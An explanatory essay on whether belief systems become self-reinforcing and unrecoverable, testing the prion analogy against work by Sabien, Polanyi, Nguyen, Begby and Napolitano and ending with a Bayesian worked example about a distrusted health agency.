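# Do belief systems become self-reinforcing and unrecoverable? The prion analogy and its limits

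## What is a prion, and what is being claimed about beliefs?

A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normally folded copies of the same protein misfold in the same way. Prions cause a small family of fatal brain diseases, including scrapie in sheep, mad cow disease in cattle and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in humans. A few writers have compared the spread of beliefs to the spread of prions. In the strongest version of the comparison, a distrustful or false set of beliefs passes from person to person by contact, its holders treat contrary evidence as support for it, and they cannot recover. The comparison depends on particular features of prions, but biology cannot settle whether beliefs behave this way.

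### How a prion works

A protein is a long chain of amino acids that must fold into a particular shape to work. The relevant protein here, PrP, sits on the surface of cells in healthy animals. Its normal form is harmless. In its other form, the same chain is folded differently, and molecules with that fold stick together.

In *Prions and protein aggregates as pathogens, self-propagating structures, biomarkers, and therapeutic targets*, Caughey, Artikis and colleagues (2025) describe how misfolded PrP converts normal PrP. Roughly, misfolded molecules stack into fibres, and the end of each fibre serves as a template. A normal molecule that joins the end has to refold completely to fit, and it then forms the new end, where the next molecule refolds. Nobody is sure what state a molecule is in when it joins. Fibres also break into fragments with their own ends, so the process speeds up. Laboratories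 use this chain reaction to detect prions. They mix a trace of misfolded protein with plenty of the normal kind, wait for some of it to convert, break up the fibres with ultrasound, and repeat until there is enough misfolded protein to measure. The process is slower in a living brain. After researchers injected prions into the brains of genetically modified mice, the misfolded protein spread through the tissue for months, and the mice reached the terminal stage at 320 days.

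A prion needs no genes to spread. It gives another molecule its own shape "simply through contact", as the anthropologist Robert Aunger puts it in *Is the Central Dogma of biology inviolate?*, which explains much of its appeal as a metaphor. The lack of genes also explains why prions survive ordinary sterilisation. Many treatments disable viruses and bacteria by damaging their DNA or RNA, and a prion has neither. Stanley Prusiner, who coined the word in 1982 and won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1997, included this resistance in his definition. Prions can still be destroyed by harsher methods. A typical protocol is an hour in sodium hydroxide or concentrated bleach, followed by an hour in an autoclave at 121 or 134 °C.

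Caughey and colleagues attribute under 1% of human prion disease cases to infection from outside, through routes such as contaminated surgical material, contaminated beef and, in the disease kuru, ritual cannibalism. In most other cases the misfolding seems to begin spontaneously, and in some an inherited mutation causes it. Not every clump of misfolded protein leads to disease. Mice injected with normal brain tissue developed small PrP clumps along the track of the needle, but had largely cleared them two weeks later. Some prions are useful, and *Mechanical prions* (2024) gives the storage of long-term memory as an example.

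### Sabien's essay

The fullest version of the comparison is in "Truth or Dare", a long essay published on the web forum LessWrong in 2025 by Duncan Sabien, an American essayist and former workshop instructor. Sabien had posted a list of prompts for the party game. Some readers loved it, while others saw a list of demands for humiliation. This made him wonder why one person finds the world friendly and safe while a neighbour with much the same upbringing finds it full of manipulators, and why both can produce plenty of evidence for their view.

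His main example is a quarrel with an acquaintance he calls Mitchell, who had made a harsh claim about a friend of Sabien's. Sabien expressed surprise, clumsily, he admits. Mitchell swore at him, and an attempt to sort things out in private went worse. Mitchell cited their earlier dealings as proof of bad faith. As Sabien tells it, those dealings had been just as ambiguous, so each hostile reading rested on the one before. Mitchell never checked whether Sabien was malicious or just clumsy, because he thought he already knew.

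Shortly after this, Sabien briefly explains what a prion is, says he won't belabour the metaphor, and compares it to what happened to him. He says he came into the exchange well-intentioned and tried two or three times to start afresh, but ended up angry and hostile, as Mitchell had been from the start. This is his own account, partly from memory, and Mitchell would presumably tell it differently. It makes clear what Sabien has in mind, but one quarrel can't show how often such things happen.

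Sabien then widens the idea from hostility to low trust in general. Friends in what he calls a gift economy help each other move furniture and don't remember who paid for dinner last. If one of them starts working out exactly what he ate and is owed, the others have a reason to keep accounts too, and Sabien thinks they rarely manage to go on as before. He thinks anxiety works in a similar way. When his child, not quite two, tackled a high climbing frame, he felt pressure from the other parents' alarm to hold the child back, though none of them was trying to pressure him. But even in Sabien's own examples, contact does not always convert people. He describes parents who frankly warned their teenage son about the risk of a day trip with an older instructor and then let him go, which he calls prion resistance.

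In all of these cases, a way of behaving spreads, whether hostility, suspicion, bookkeeping or worry, and it need not involve a false belief. Sabien insists that people who see the world as dangerous usually have sensible reasons, and that when he asks about their lives, he finds their lives really have been unsafe.

His claim about beliefs concerns what he calls a memetic trap, a set of ideas that already has an answer to any evidence that might make someone doubt it. His first example is Christianity as seen from the inside, where a believer can explain an awkward fact as a test of faith or the work of Satan. His second is cynicism. If Mitchell expects everyone to be a manipulator, an act of kindness will not change his mind, because he would expect a clever manipulator to act kindly.

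Sabien joins these pieces into a loop. Someone has a few bad experiences, concludes that this is how the world works, and becomes guarded. Other people respond to the guardedness, so the person's next experiences are worse than they would otherwise have been and fit the conclusion. Sabien gives two reasons why the person's surroundings change. People tend to return the treatment they get, which is the part he compares to a prion. Easygoing people also stop inviting anxious and hostile people, who are left with one another for company. This second process is sorting, which can happen without anyone changing.

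Sabien is gloomy about recovery but not hopeless. He believes that people can get out, and that well-meant attempts to help them often fail. Under the heading "Escape velocity", he compares the work to turning a desert into a forest, where only the hardiest grasses grow at first and each generation of plants prepares the soil for the next. He writes that someone who has learned distrust from ten thousand small experiences needs ten thousand more just to get back to zero, then concedes that this is an overstatement. He adds that a single betrayal can undo years of progress, and he calls the darkening of a person "(mostly) a one-way ratchet". Yet his main example is a severely abused girl who had the symptoms of a psychopath at six and, after years of intensive treatment, grew up to become a nurse. The case is weak evidence. A reader pointed out beneath the essay that the therapy was dangerous,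 that a ten-year-old had died during a session of this kind of treatment, and that the girl may simply have been lucky. Another reader thought a sincere apology and a question about what he had missed might have reached Mitchell. Sabien replied that he had once made an apology that the other person accepted with thanks and years later ridiculed behind his back.

### Other uses of the comparison

There is no established prion theory of belief. Aunger came closest to one in *The Electric Meme*, his 2002 book on memes, the supposed units of culture that copy themselves from mind to mind as genes do from body to body. He took prions and computer viruses as his models of copying without genes. Kirkus Reviews expected sceptical readers to remain unconvinced, and Aunger himself later had doubts. In *What's the matter with memes?*, he argues that ideas probably do not copy themselves in the strict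 sense. Because brains never touch, a listener has to rebuild the speaker's idea from words that carry only part of it, and the result often differs from the original.

Two other uses of the prion analogy concern AI. A LessWrong post, *The prion theory of artificial intelligence*, applies it to undesirable patterns of reasoning that pass from one AI model to the next in training. In an undated paper, Smith argues that AI systems that learn from their own outputs become contaminated, that the same happens to any body of knowledge that builds on its own output, and that no later treatment can remove the contamination. Smith's argument is much closer to the bold claim than anything in Sabien.

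Writers compare beliefs to viruses far more often than to prions. Quillette's *Why Mind Viruses Are Real* (2024) lists three recent books, by writers of differing politics, that describe bad ideas as infections or parasites. It defends the notion but acknowledges that likening other people's beliefs to pathogens can be an easy way to discredit them. The bold claim also appears without a comparison to germs. In a passage on schizophrenic delusions, The Humanist's *Can Bacteria Help Us Understand Religion?* describes a story in the sufferer's mind that becomes "utterly impervious to rational disconfirmation", so that any challenge to it serves as further proof. It likens the result to many conspiracy theories and some forms of religious belief.

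### Four claims in one

The bold claim is really several, and they can come apart. Take a woman, Ruth, who believes that a childhood vaccine is harmful and that doctors know this and conceal it. The second half of her belief matters as much as the first. In an interview, UCSF's *Why smart people fall for false information*, a clinician who has written a book on false beliefs puts mistrust of institutions and scientific experts among their three main drivers, next to misinformation and motivated reasoning. To say that Ruth's beliefs are like a prion might mean any of the following:

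- Resistance: correction has little effect on what she believes.
- Self-reinforcement: contrary evidence strengthens her belief.
- Spread by conversion: people like Ruth turn others into believers by contact.
- Irreversibility: no realistic evidence or experience will bring her back.

Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that the vaccine is harmful, and she reads a clear, well-supported account of its safety record. She and others like her are resistant if their confidence falls only to about 88%, but not if it falls to 60%, even though most of them would still think the vaccine is harmful. This test requires a good correction, because a weak argument should leave people's confidence roughly unchanged.

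Self-reinforcement, by contrast, predicts that Ruth will end up surer than if she had never read the correction, at, say, 95%. A fair test therefore needs a similar group of people who never see the correction, and any result at or below that group's level of confidence counts against the claim. Self-reinforcement is easily confused with explaining evidence away. If Ruth dismisses the correction as what doctors would say and remains at 90%, her belief has survived without getting stronger. The Humanist treats the two as the same, but a belief that grows stronger when challenged is not impervious to challenges. The prion analogy does not fit self-reinforcement either, because exposure to bleach does not make prions grow.

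Spread is harder to observe. If most of Ruth's friends share her view, she may have persuaded them, but she may also have drifted towards people who already agreed with her, or they may all have watched the same film. Only persuasion is conversion, and identifying it requires knowing what the friends believed before they met her. The claim fails if people who come into contact with believers are no more likely to adopt the belief than similar people who do not. A convert must also resemble the source. Aunger makes resemblance in the relevant respects a condition of true copying, and a converted protein goes on to convert others. By that standard the quarrel with Mitchell is a doubtful case. Sabien came away furious with one man, but he did not conclude that people in general are out to get him, and the rest of his essay recommends trust. Similarly, Ruth's sister might lose her temper and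 stop speaking to her, but still vaccinate her own children on schedule.

Irreversibility is the strongest of the four claims and the hardest to establish with evidence. "Realistic" here means something that could happen in an ordinary life, such as a long friendship with a nurse, a child's illness, or a falling-out with the people who introduced Ruth to the idea. If people who held her view as firmly as she does have given it up after events like these, the claim that nobody comes back is false. One could still claim that hardly anyone does, but only a study that follows believers for years could support that claim about rates. An experiment in which Ruth reads a page and answers questions twenty minutes later can show only resistance.

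A belief that is merely hard to change can look permanent for a long time. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of mathematical models of social ties and belief, describes simulated people whose beliefs support one another in a stable system. Incompatible messages from a few neighbours have very little chance of changing such a person's beliefs. Once enough neighbours push in the same direction, the chance rises sharply, and the person may switch to a rival system that is just as stable. These are models, not observations of real believers, but they show how Ruth might have ten failed conversations and be no less recoverable than someone who changes her mind at the first, if none of the ten put enough pressure on her beliefs.

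## How can a belief lead its holder to reject the evidence against it?

Suppose ten people have tried and failed to talk Ruth out of her view of the vaccine. She may have had an explanation for everything they told her, or she may have distrusted them or the doctors they quoted. She could do either without being stupid. People whose beliefs are true do both too, so it is harder than one might expect to say what Ruth is doing wrong.

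### Explaining the evidence away

The classic case is the poison oracle of the Azande, a central African people among whom the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived in the late 1920s. To answer important questions, they gave chickens *benge*, a poison extracted from a creeper, addressed the poison in ritual words, and read the answer from what happened to the bird. Sometimes they got a yes and then immediately a no to the same question. To a European this looked like a refutation, but Evans-Pritchard listed eight ways Azande could explain it. For instance, someone might have gathered the wrong creeper or broken a taboo, or the owners of the forest might have taken offence and spoiled the poison.

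Evans-Pritchard also asked what would happen if someone gave a chicken the poison (*benge*) without the ritual words. Azande did not know and did not care, since nobody would waste good poison on finding out. He predicted that if a European ran the test and the bird died, Azande would say that the *benge* had been bad. He wrote that they "reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs" but had no other idiom in which to reason against those beliefs. A Zande could conclude that a particular witch doctor was a fraud, but did not conclude that witch doctors in general had no power.

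In *The Stability of Beliefs* (1952), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi finds three sources of stability in this account. He calls the first circularity. A Zande who gets a puzzling result from the oracle can explain it by witchcraft, and if he starts to doubt witchcraft, he can remember how often the oracle has detected it. Polanyi compares this to a dictionary, which removes doubts about one word by using other words that are not in doubt at the moment. Because objections come one at a time, the rest of the system is available to answer each one.

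People who share a belief system can also confirm it for one another. Polanyi retells an explorer's story about two African men who went looking for honey. One found four trees full of it and the other found only one. When a lion killed the luckier man, a soothsayer said that the dead man's envious companion had turned himself into the lion. The companion denied it. But he too assumed that nobody dies by accident, and he had always trusted the oracle, so he confessed when the poison ordeal went against him. Polanyi takes the confession as sincere, but the explorer also mentions torture, which makes the confession poor evidence of what the man believed.

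Polanyi's second source of stability is a reserve of further explanations, such as the eight for an oracle that contradicts itself. He calls this reserve epicyclical, after the extra circles that astronomers once added to their models to match the planets' observed paths. His modern example is a Soviet trial in which one of twelve Poles accused together refused to confess. The refusal strengthened the prosecution's case because it seemed to show that the other confessions were genuine.

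The third source, which Polanyi calls suppressed nucleation, keeps a rival idea from forming. The term comes from chemistry, where a crystal cannot grow until a first speck of it has formed. A Zande would need to see many cases of natural poisoning to grasp the idea, but without the idea each case looks pointless, so he forgets it before the next one arrives. Polanyi saw the same indifference in the response to a Soviet embassy clerk in Ottawa, who spent two days in 1945 trying to interest people in documents that proved Soviet atomic espionage, while nobody paid attention.

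Polanyi goes further and says that each defeated objection strengthens the whole system. That would be self-reinforcement, but his evidence for it is weak. It comes from an ethnography and some memoirs, and nobody measured how sure the Azande or the prosecutors were before and after they answered an objection. His material shows resistance much more clearly. It does not show irreversibility, because the former Marxist and former Freudian he quotes on how such a system feels from inside had both left theirs.

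Karl Popper noticed that some doctrines also explain why people reject them. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he describes Marxists who attributed disbelief to class interest, and psychoanalysts who attributed it to repressions that still needed treatment. He also recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained the case without having seen the child, and when Popper asked how he could be so sure, he cited his thousandfold experience. Popper thought Adler might have simply interpreted each earlier case in the light of the theory too. Those cases would then be no evidence for the theory, because it could explain anything people did.

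A belief system with an answer to everything, like Sabien's memetic traps, is self-sealing. Some systems become self-sealing through what philosophers call immunising strategies, which are excuses that a defender brings in from outside the theory when evidence goes against it. With conspiracy theories, the excuses follow from the theory itself. As the philosopher Maarten Boudry explains in *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, plotters hide their tracks, so a believer expects to find no evidence of the plot and even some evidence against it. The believer can suppose that the plotters bribed an eyewitness who contradicts the theory, or that a newspaper that investigated and found nothing is in on the plot.

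Boudry's main example is the theory that explosives brought down the Twin Towers in 2001. Preparing a large building for demolition takes weeks or months, and nobody who worked in the towers noticed anything. A believer can answer that we only hear about the conspiracies that failed, and that the plotters leaked small secrets so that the public would think secrets always come out. Boudry likens conspiracy theories to black holes, an image he takes from the philosopher Stephen Law, and writes of a point of no return. He offers no evidence that anyone has reached it. He says he sometimes feels the pull of these theories, though he firmly rejects them.

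### Distrusting whoever brings the evidence

Distrusting a source takes less ingenuity than explaining away each new piece of evidence. Ruth can dismiss a leaflet without reading it if she thinks she knows what sort of people wrote it.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of group that people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble do not hear outside sources, but nobody has taught them to distrust those sources. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics. They are intelligent and reliable, and he learns everything about new opera and ballet from them, but he could miss that his country is sliding into fascism. Telling him would be enough to correct this.

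Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outside sources, so contrary evidence from those sources may not change their minds. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group that creates a large gap in trust between members and outsiders, by casting doubt on outsiders' honesty or competence and by praising its own members. Members must also accept certain core beliefs, including beliefs that justify this gap. The distrust sustains itself because trusted insiders keep saying that outsiders lie, and outsiders cannot correct them when no member believes what outsiders say.

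Nguyen builds on a 2008 study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh and other conservative media. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream press as a whole and gave his listeners their own vocabulary. When he answered an opposing view, he also gave listeners reasons to think badly of anyone who held it. Nguyen believes he has seen echo chambers form around anti-vaccination, liberal activism, philosophies of child-rearing and the exercise programme CrossFit.

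Some researchers doubt that echo chambers matter much, because records of what people read and watch show that most see news from across the political spectrum. Nguyen replies that such records can only count against bubbles, where people don't hear the other side, because someone in an echo chamber can hear it every day and believe none of it. This is a fair reply, but he then needs evidence about how people treat the outside sources they hear, and his article has little of it.

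Distrust can also lead someone to count many opinions as one. If a hundred doctors have studied the vaccine independently and all think it safe, their agreement should weigh heavily with Ruth. But if she thinks they all take their line from one manufacturer, she will count their agreement as only the manufacturer's opinion. Nguyen describes people discounting the agreement of climate scientists in this way. He notes that people make the opposite mistake about their own side. If someone picks his advisers because they like the Paleo diet, and is then impressed that they all recommend it, he is counting his own opinion several times.

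Nguyen thinks echo chambers can also turn outside criticism into support, through what he calls a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. In his toy example, a cult leader teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will try to hide this by calling the group a cult. When outsiders do call it a cult, the followers are untroubled because they expected it. The leader's correct prediction also gives them some reason to trust him more, including about what outsiders will say next.

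The second effect is the doubtful one. Outsiders would call the group a cult whether or not the ghosts existed, and a leader who had invented the ghosts could have predicted this just as easily. The prediction should therefore earn a leader very little trust, and followers who give him more are making a mistake.

Nguyen's real example is Pizzagate, a 2016 conspiracy theory about a child sex trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a member of a forum where the theory flourished, went into the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children, and surrendered to the police. The forum decided that Welch was a paid actor and that the episode was further proof of a cover-up. This is disagreement reinforcement, at least in what people posted. But Welch, who had believed the theory firmly enough to risk his life and other people's, gave up the search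 when he saw the building for himself. His evidence was direct, whereas most evidence about vaccines or the climate reaches people through long chains of trust, as Nguyen stresses.

### Warning people about what others will say

Nguyen takes part of his mechanism from Endre Begby, who coined the term "evidential preemption" for warning people that others will contradict a claim, so that the contradiction carries less weight when it comes. Begby expresses it as "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". One of his examples is the television host Bill O'Reilly, who told viewers in 2015 that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were automation and the high cost of doing business. By mentioning Obama's explanation first, O'Reilly could weaken its effect on viewers without showing that it was wrong.

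Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) argues that such a warning can make it reasonable, as well as psychologically easy, to disregard the later contradiction. If I am justified in taking your word for something, I am normally also justified in assuming that you have looked at a fair sample of the evidence. So if I accept your claim, I should also accept your judgment that the opposing evidence does not overturn it. When I later run into that evidence, you have already taken it into account for me.

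Other philosophers disagree. In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Tim Butzer (2024) asks us to imagine stopping a stranger to ask the time. If she says it is two o'clock, you would normally believe her. If she adds that others may tell you it is four, you should trust her less. Begby had already set such cases aside, because nobody has a motive to mislead people about the time, and he expects preemption to work best where there is open hostility. Butzer therefore turns to abortion law. A random passer-by tells you that the Supreme Court was wrong to overturn *Roe v. Wade* and that others will say it was right. The next person you ask says it was right. It would be absurd to trust the first passer-by more for predicting this. If a professor of constitutional law gives you the same warning, you can reasonably ignore what you hear in a bar afterwards, but you could have done so without the warning,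 because you trust the professor.

Thomas Kelly, another critic, imagines two equally good experts, each ready to warn you about the other, and a coin toss that decides which of them you meet first. It would be odd if the coin settled what you ought to believe. Begby concedes this case but defends another, in which you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. Here, he thinks, Smith's warning about Jones does count. Butzer answers that Smith has also just told you that Jones disagrees, and that you should lower your confidence a little on the spot. The warning only changes when you take the disagreement into account. (Butzer ends his article by assuring readers that any defence Begby mounts will fail.)

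Butzer's argument seems stronger to me, and it shows how Ruth could go wrong. Suppose a midwife she trusts tells her the vaccine is harmful and adds that doctors will deny it. Ruth has now learned that doctors disagree with the midwife, so she should immediately become somewhat less sure that the vaccine is harmful. If she does, she can reasonably keep the same level of confidence when she reads a doctor's leaflet the next week. But if she doesn't adjust when she hears the warning, and doesn't adjust when she reads the leaflet because she was expecting it, she never takes the doctors' disagreement into account. Butzer accepts that preemption often persuades people, but experiments are needed to find out how often they skip the adjustment.

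### Beliefs that no ordinary evidence can reach

M. Giulia Napolitano's *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* (2021) describes self-insulation as a way an individual can hold a belief. A belief in a conspiracy is self-insulated if the believer uses the conspiracy itself to dismiss any evidence against it that she could meet in normal circumstances, which exclude time travel and mind-reading. Such evidence leaves her confidence unchanged, so P(C|E) = P(C), where C is the conspiracy and E is any such piece of evidence.

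Each of the three can occur without the others. Ruth might insulate her belief without belonging to any group. Someone in an echo chamber might still change their mind on seeing the right evidence, as Welch did. An honest doctor uses preemption when she warns a patient about a quack.

Believing in a conspiracy does not by itself insulate someone from counterevidence. Napolitano gives the example of a man who thinks acupuncture cures most common diseases and that drug companies have hidden the proof. He can dismiss a study that the companies paid for, but if his belief is shaken when acupuncture fails to cure his own flu, it was still open to evidence.

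Napolitano then asks whether a self-insulated belief could ever be rational, and considers two ways it might be. The believer could be completely certain, but nobody can reasonably be certain of a secret plot. Or the evidence could be irrelevant, because it is equally likely whether or not the conspiracy exists. This can happen only when the theory is very vague. "Somebody was behind the attacks of 11 September and is hiding the truth" fits any discovery, but it also predicts nothing in particular. "Officials planted explosives in the steel beams" can be tested, because investigators can look for the residue. If they find too little, a believer can suppose that the investigators were part of the plot, and then that whoever checked their work was too. The believer can keep this up indefinitely, but Napolitano considers it irrational to adjust the theory after each failure.

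Napolitano is responding to the philosopher Brian Keeley, who argued that people who think someone is planting false evidence can reasonably expect to find it. Keeley also wrote that believers can treat evidence against a conspiracy as evidence for it. Napolitano finds this hard to make sense of. In her view, believers can at most reasonably claim that the evidence makes no difference. If she is right, a conspiracy theory can justify some resistance to contrary evidence but never self-reinforcement, in which a believer grows surer after reading a refutation.

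Napolitano does not estimate how many people hold beliefs in this way. She notes that people can abandon a self-insulated belief, though not in response to evidence, so self-insulation does not make a belief irreversible.

### An argument for ignoring evidence

In 1972 the American philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that seems to permit everyone who knows anything to stop listening. It has become known as the dogmatism paradox. Applied to Ruth's doctor, who knows that the vaccine is safe, it runs roughly like this:

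1. If the doctor knows that the vaccine is safe, then it is safe.
2. If it is safe, then any evidence that it is harmful points towards something false, and so is misleading.
3. The doctor can work this out for herself. So she knows that all evidence of harm is misleading, including evidence she has not yet seen.
4. People may ignore evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. So the doctor may ignore all future evidence that the vaccine is harmful.

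The conclusion is plainly wrong, but each step seems reasonable. Gilbert Harman, who published the puzzle in his book *Thought* in 1973, replied that new evidence can destroy the knowledge on which the argument depends. Suppose the doctor can truly say on Monday that any evidence of harm would be misleading, but on Tuesday she reads a large, careful study reporting that the vaccine damages the heart. She may no longer have good enough grounds to know that the vaccine is safe. If so, she also no longer knows that the study is misleading, and she isn't justified in ignoring it, even if it later turns out to be a fluke.

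Harman's reply works for evidence that the doctor has read. It works less well if she decides in advance not to read any, because she can't lose her knowledge by reading a study she never opens. Most people do something like this. Few would read a flat-earth pamphlet with an open mind, and lack of time is a good enough reason. Still, Kripke's argument applies only to people who really know. The vaccine isn't harmful, so Ruth can't know that it is, but she thinks she does, and the argument will seem as good to her as it does to her doctor.

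### True beliefs have the same protection

Explaining away contrary evidence and distrusting the people who present it do not by themselves make a belief unsound. A physicist offered a perpetual-motion machine doesn't ask to see the salesman's data. If he shows her the machine running, she suspects a hidden battery. If an engineer vouches for him, she wonders who paid the engineer. Her reasoning has the circularity and the reserve of explanations that Polanyi described, but she is right.

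Polanyi insisted on this point, and his best examples come from his own subject, chemistry. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had proposed that salts and acids split into charged particles in water, in proportions that followed a law. From the start, measurements fitted the law for weak acids such as vinegar and contradicted it for common salt. For more than thirty years chemists called the contradictory results "anomalies" and went on believing the law. Polanyi remembered being amazed when he first heard someone suggest, around 1919, that the anomalies refuted it. In another case, the English chemist H. B. Baker reported that extreme drying stopped reactions that are normally very fast. Some of his samples took up to three years to dry, so when others could not repeat his results, it was reasonable to think they had not dried theirs enough. By about 1930 chemists no longer found the results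 credible and had lost interest, although nobody had disproved them. Polanyi compared this to the Azande shrugging at the idea of giving *benge* without the ritual words, and said only that he believed science was more often right about what to ignore.

Even distrust of most people can be justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have done well to believe that most people around him were corrupt and out to undermine his true beliefs. A member of an echo chamber might describe his own situation in the same words.

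Neil Levy has made the most thorough case that people like Ruth are often reasoning well. Levy (2019), in *Due deference to denialism*, argues that those who reject climate science or evolution often seem no less rational or informed than most who accept them. Everyone has to rely on others, and chooses whom to rely on by looking for signs of competence and goodwill. Once a subject becomes political, merely making a claim can mark the speaker as an opponent, and opponents seem to lack goodwill. Levy (2022) extends the argument in *Bad Beliefs*, a book he began with the intention of blaming bad beliefs on failures of rationality, before changing his mind during the pandemic lockdowns. He compares people who hold such beliefs to a tourist who correctly reads a map from the tourist office but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

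The signs of trustworthiness that people look for are also easy to fake. *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* (Porter, 2024) describes how manipulators imitate ability, benevolence and integrity. For example, the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones ran a news site that once advertised "a strong bias for telling the truth". A reasonably careful person with no special vice can fall for this.

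Simion takes the opposite view in *Resistance to Evidence*. She argues that people are obliged to form and update their beliefs on the evidence available to them, and that someone who resists easily available evidence is malfunctioning. Levy's map comparison assumes that the tourist has no reason to suspect tampering, but Ruth knows that nearly every doctor disagrees with her. She is more like a tourist who can easily buy another map and has noticed that all the others show the station somewhere else. Levy can answer that Ruth has reasons to distrust those doctors, and perhaps she does. But then her case depends on how good those reasons are, and they aren't good just because everyone has to trust somebody.

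Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, defends echo chambers. He argues that political information comes mixed with deception and nobody can check it all alone, so people need to rely on others' judgment. They cannot be neutral about whom to choose, because someone who believes a thing on good evidence must think that another well-informed person would probably believe it too. So they turn to people who agree with them, and reasonably gain confidence from the agreement. They also notice others who disagree with them about gun control, abortion, immigration and much else. If these others seem wrong nearly every time, they become what Begby calls "anti-peers", whose disagreement gives people a reason to be more confident in their own views.

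If that last step is sound, self-reinforcement can be rational, but only against anti-peers, people who are wrong more often than a coin toss would be. Most unreliable people are right some of the time, and their opinions deserve little weight in either direction. Begby's believers identify anti-peers by comparing their opponents' answers with their own, so every disagreement counts against the opponents no matter who is right. The agreement of friends has the same fault that Nguyen found in the Paleo dieter's advisers. If I chose my friends because they share my view of the vaccine, I learn nothing from their agreement about it, though they might still be worth asking about something new. Begby does at least show that a sensible person in a hostile environment could end up in an echo chamber, and that the echo chamber might protect her from being deceived.

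### When distrust is healthy

Begby discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's view that a good echo chamber is one that reliably leads its members to the truth. This may well be correct, but it doesn't much help the people inside, who all believe that theirs is the reliable one. Begby objects that the view also doesn't settle whether a particular member is reasoning badly, since she may have been unlucky in where she started.

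A more useful question is what a distrusted source could do to earn trust back. A perpetual-motion salesman could let engineers chosen by a sceptical physicist take his machine apart, reassemble it and run it for a year in a locked room. She would not expect it to work, but if it did, she would have to reconsider. An opponent of the Nazis who distrusted a newspaper could give it some credit for reports that letters from abroad confirmed. In both cases, the distrust depends on what the source has done. Nguyen objects that echo chambers discredit people "solely on the basis of their being outsiders", which outsiders can change only by joining.

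Suppose that the health agency Ruth distrusts withdraws a different vaccine because its own staff found a rare side effect, and the public blames the agency. If she thinks slightly better of the agency, her distrust is healthy in this sense, even if she remains 90% sure about the original vaccine. If she decides that the agency gave up one vaccine to look honest about the rest, one can ask her how an honest agency would have behaved. Boudry suggests giving up a conspiracy theory once it needs extraordinarily clever and powerful conspirators to survive. Ruth's theory would be close to that point, since it requires an agency willing to sacrifice its own products and reputation to keep up appearances.

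Ruth also has to be able to judge the source's record by something other than the belief in dispute. If she counts it as an error every time the agency calls her vaccine safe, the agency's record can only get worse, as with Begby's anti-peers. A fairer test would be whether the agency's forecasts of flu outbreaks came true, or whether its advice helped when her own child was ill.

This test concerns the kind of distrust a person has, not whether the belief is true. The chemists who kept Arrhenius's law for thirty years were mistaken about salt, but they kept measuring the anomalies and printing them in their textbooks, and they gave up the law when someone worked out a better theory. Another person might believe something true and refuse to consider any evidence against it. The kind of distrust can also be hard to identify, because it depends on how the person would respond to things that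 have not happened yet. Ruth might sincerely say that nothing the agency did could regain her trust, and be wrong about herself.

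## Can distrust trap someone who reasons correctly?

Ruth can explain away what doctors tell her, or distrust them, without obviously reasoning badly. Probability theory allows a stricter test, because it specifies exactly how much a piece of evidence should change a person's opinions, given the ones she started with. Distrust alone can trap even someone who follows its rules, making her surer of a falsehood each time she hears the truth, but only if she suspects something fairly unusual about her sources.

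### Bayes' rule

The rule for changing one's mind is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 95% sure of a claim gives odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. When new evidence arrives, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

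A ratio below 1 lowers her confidence, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing.

Suppose Ruth is 95% sure that the vaccine is harmful, and a health agency reports that it is safe. If she knew that the agency was right 90% of the time, she would expect a 10% chance of this report if the vaccine were harmful and a 90% chance if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is one ninth, so her odds that the vaccine is harmful should fall from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, or 68% confidence.

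But Ruth doesn't know how reliable the agency is. She has to use the same report to judge both the vaccine and the agency, and each judgment affects the other.

### A source that might be guessing

Say Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that the agency is reliable in this sense, and a 30% chance that its reports are no better than a coin toss. If the vaccine is harmful, the probability of a "safe" report is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. If the vaccine is safe, it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The likelihood ratio is 0.28, so her confidence that the vaccine is harmful falls to 84%. Her trust in the agency also drops, from 70% to 40%, because she was so sure of the harm that she expected a reliable agency to say "safe" only 14% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

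An onlooker who takes the agency's word for its own accuracy would think Ruth has changed her belief too little. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a paper in economic theory, examines when updating that looks faulty in this way is actually correct for someone who only partly believes a source's account of its evidence. Such a person blends that account with a fallback of her own, in proportion to her trust, which is how Ruth arrived at 0.78.

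She might seem to be heading for a trap, since the next report will come from an agency she trusts less. But if the agency keeps reporting that the vaccine is safe, this happens:

| "Safe" reports so far | Confidence that the vaccine is harmful | Trust in the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 70% |
| 1 | 84% | 40% |
| 2 | 71% | 32% |
| 3 | 57% | 41% |
| 5 | 30% | 69% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% |

Her trust falls at first and then recovers, because an agency that was guessing would rarely give the same answer every time. It would say "safe" five times in a row only about 3% of the time, while a reliable agency would do so 59% of the time if the vaccine were safe. By the fifth report, the best explanation of what she has heard is that the vaccine is safe and the agency is reliable.

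The table applies only if the reports are independent given the kind of source, as five separate studies might be. If the agency reprints one press release five times, Ruth has received one report and should stay at 84%.

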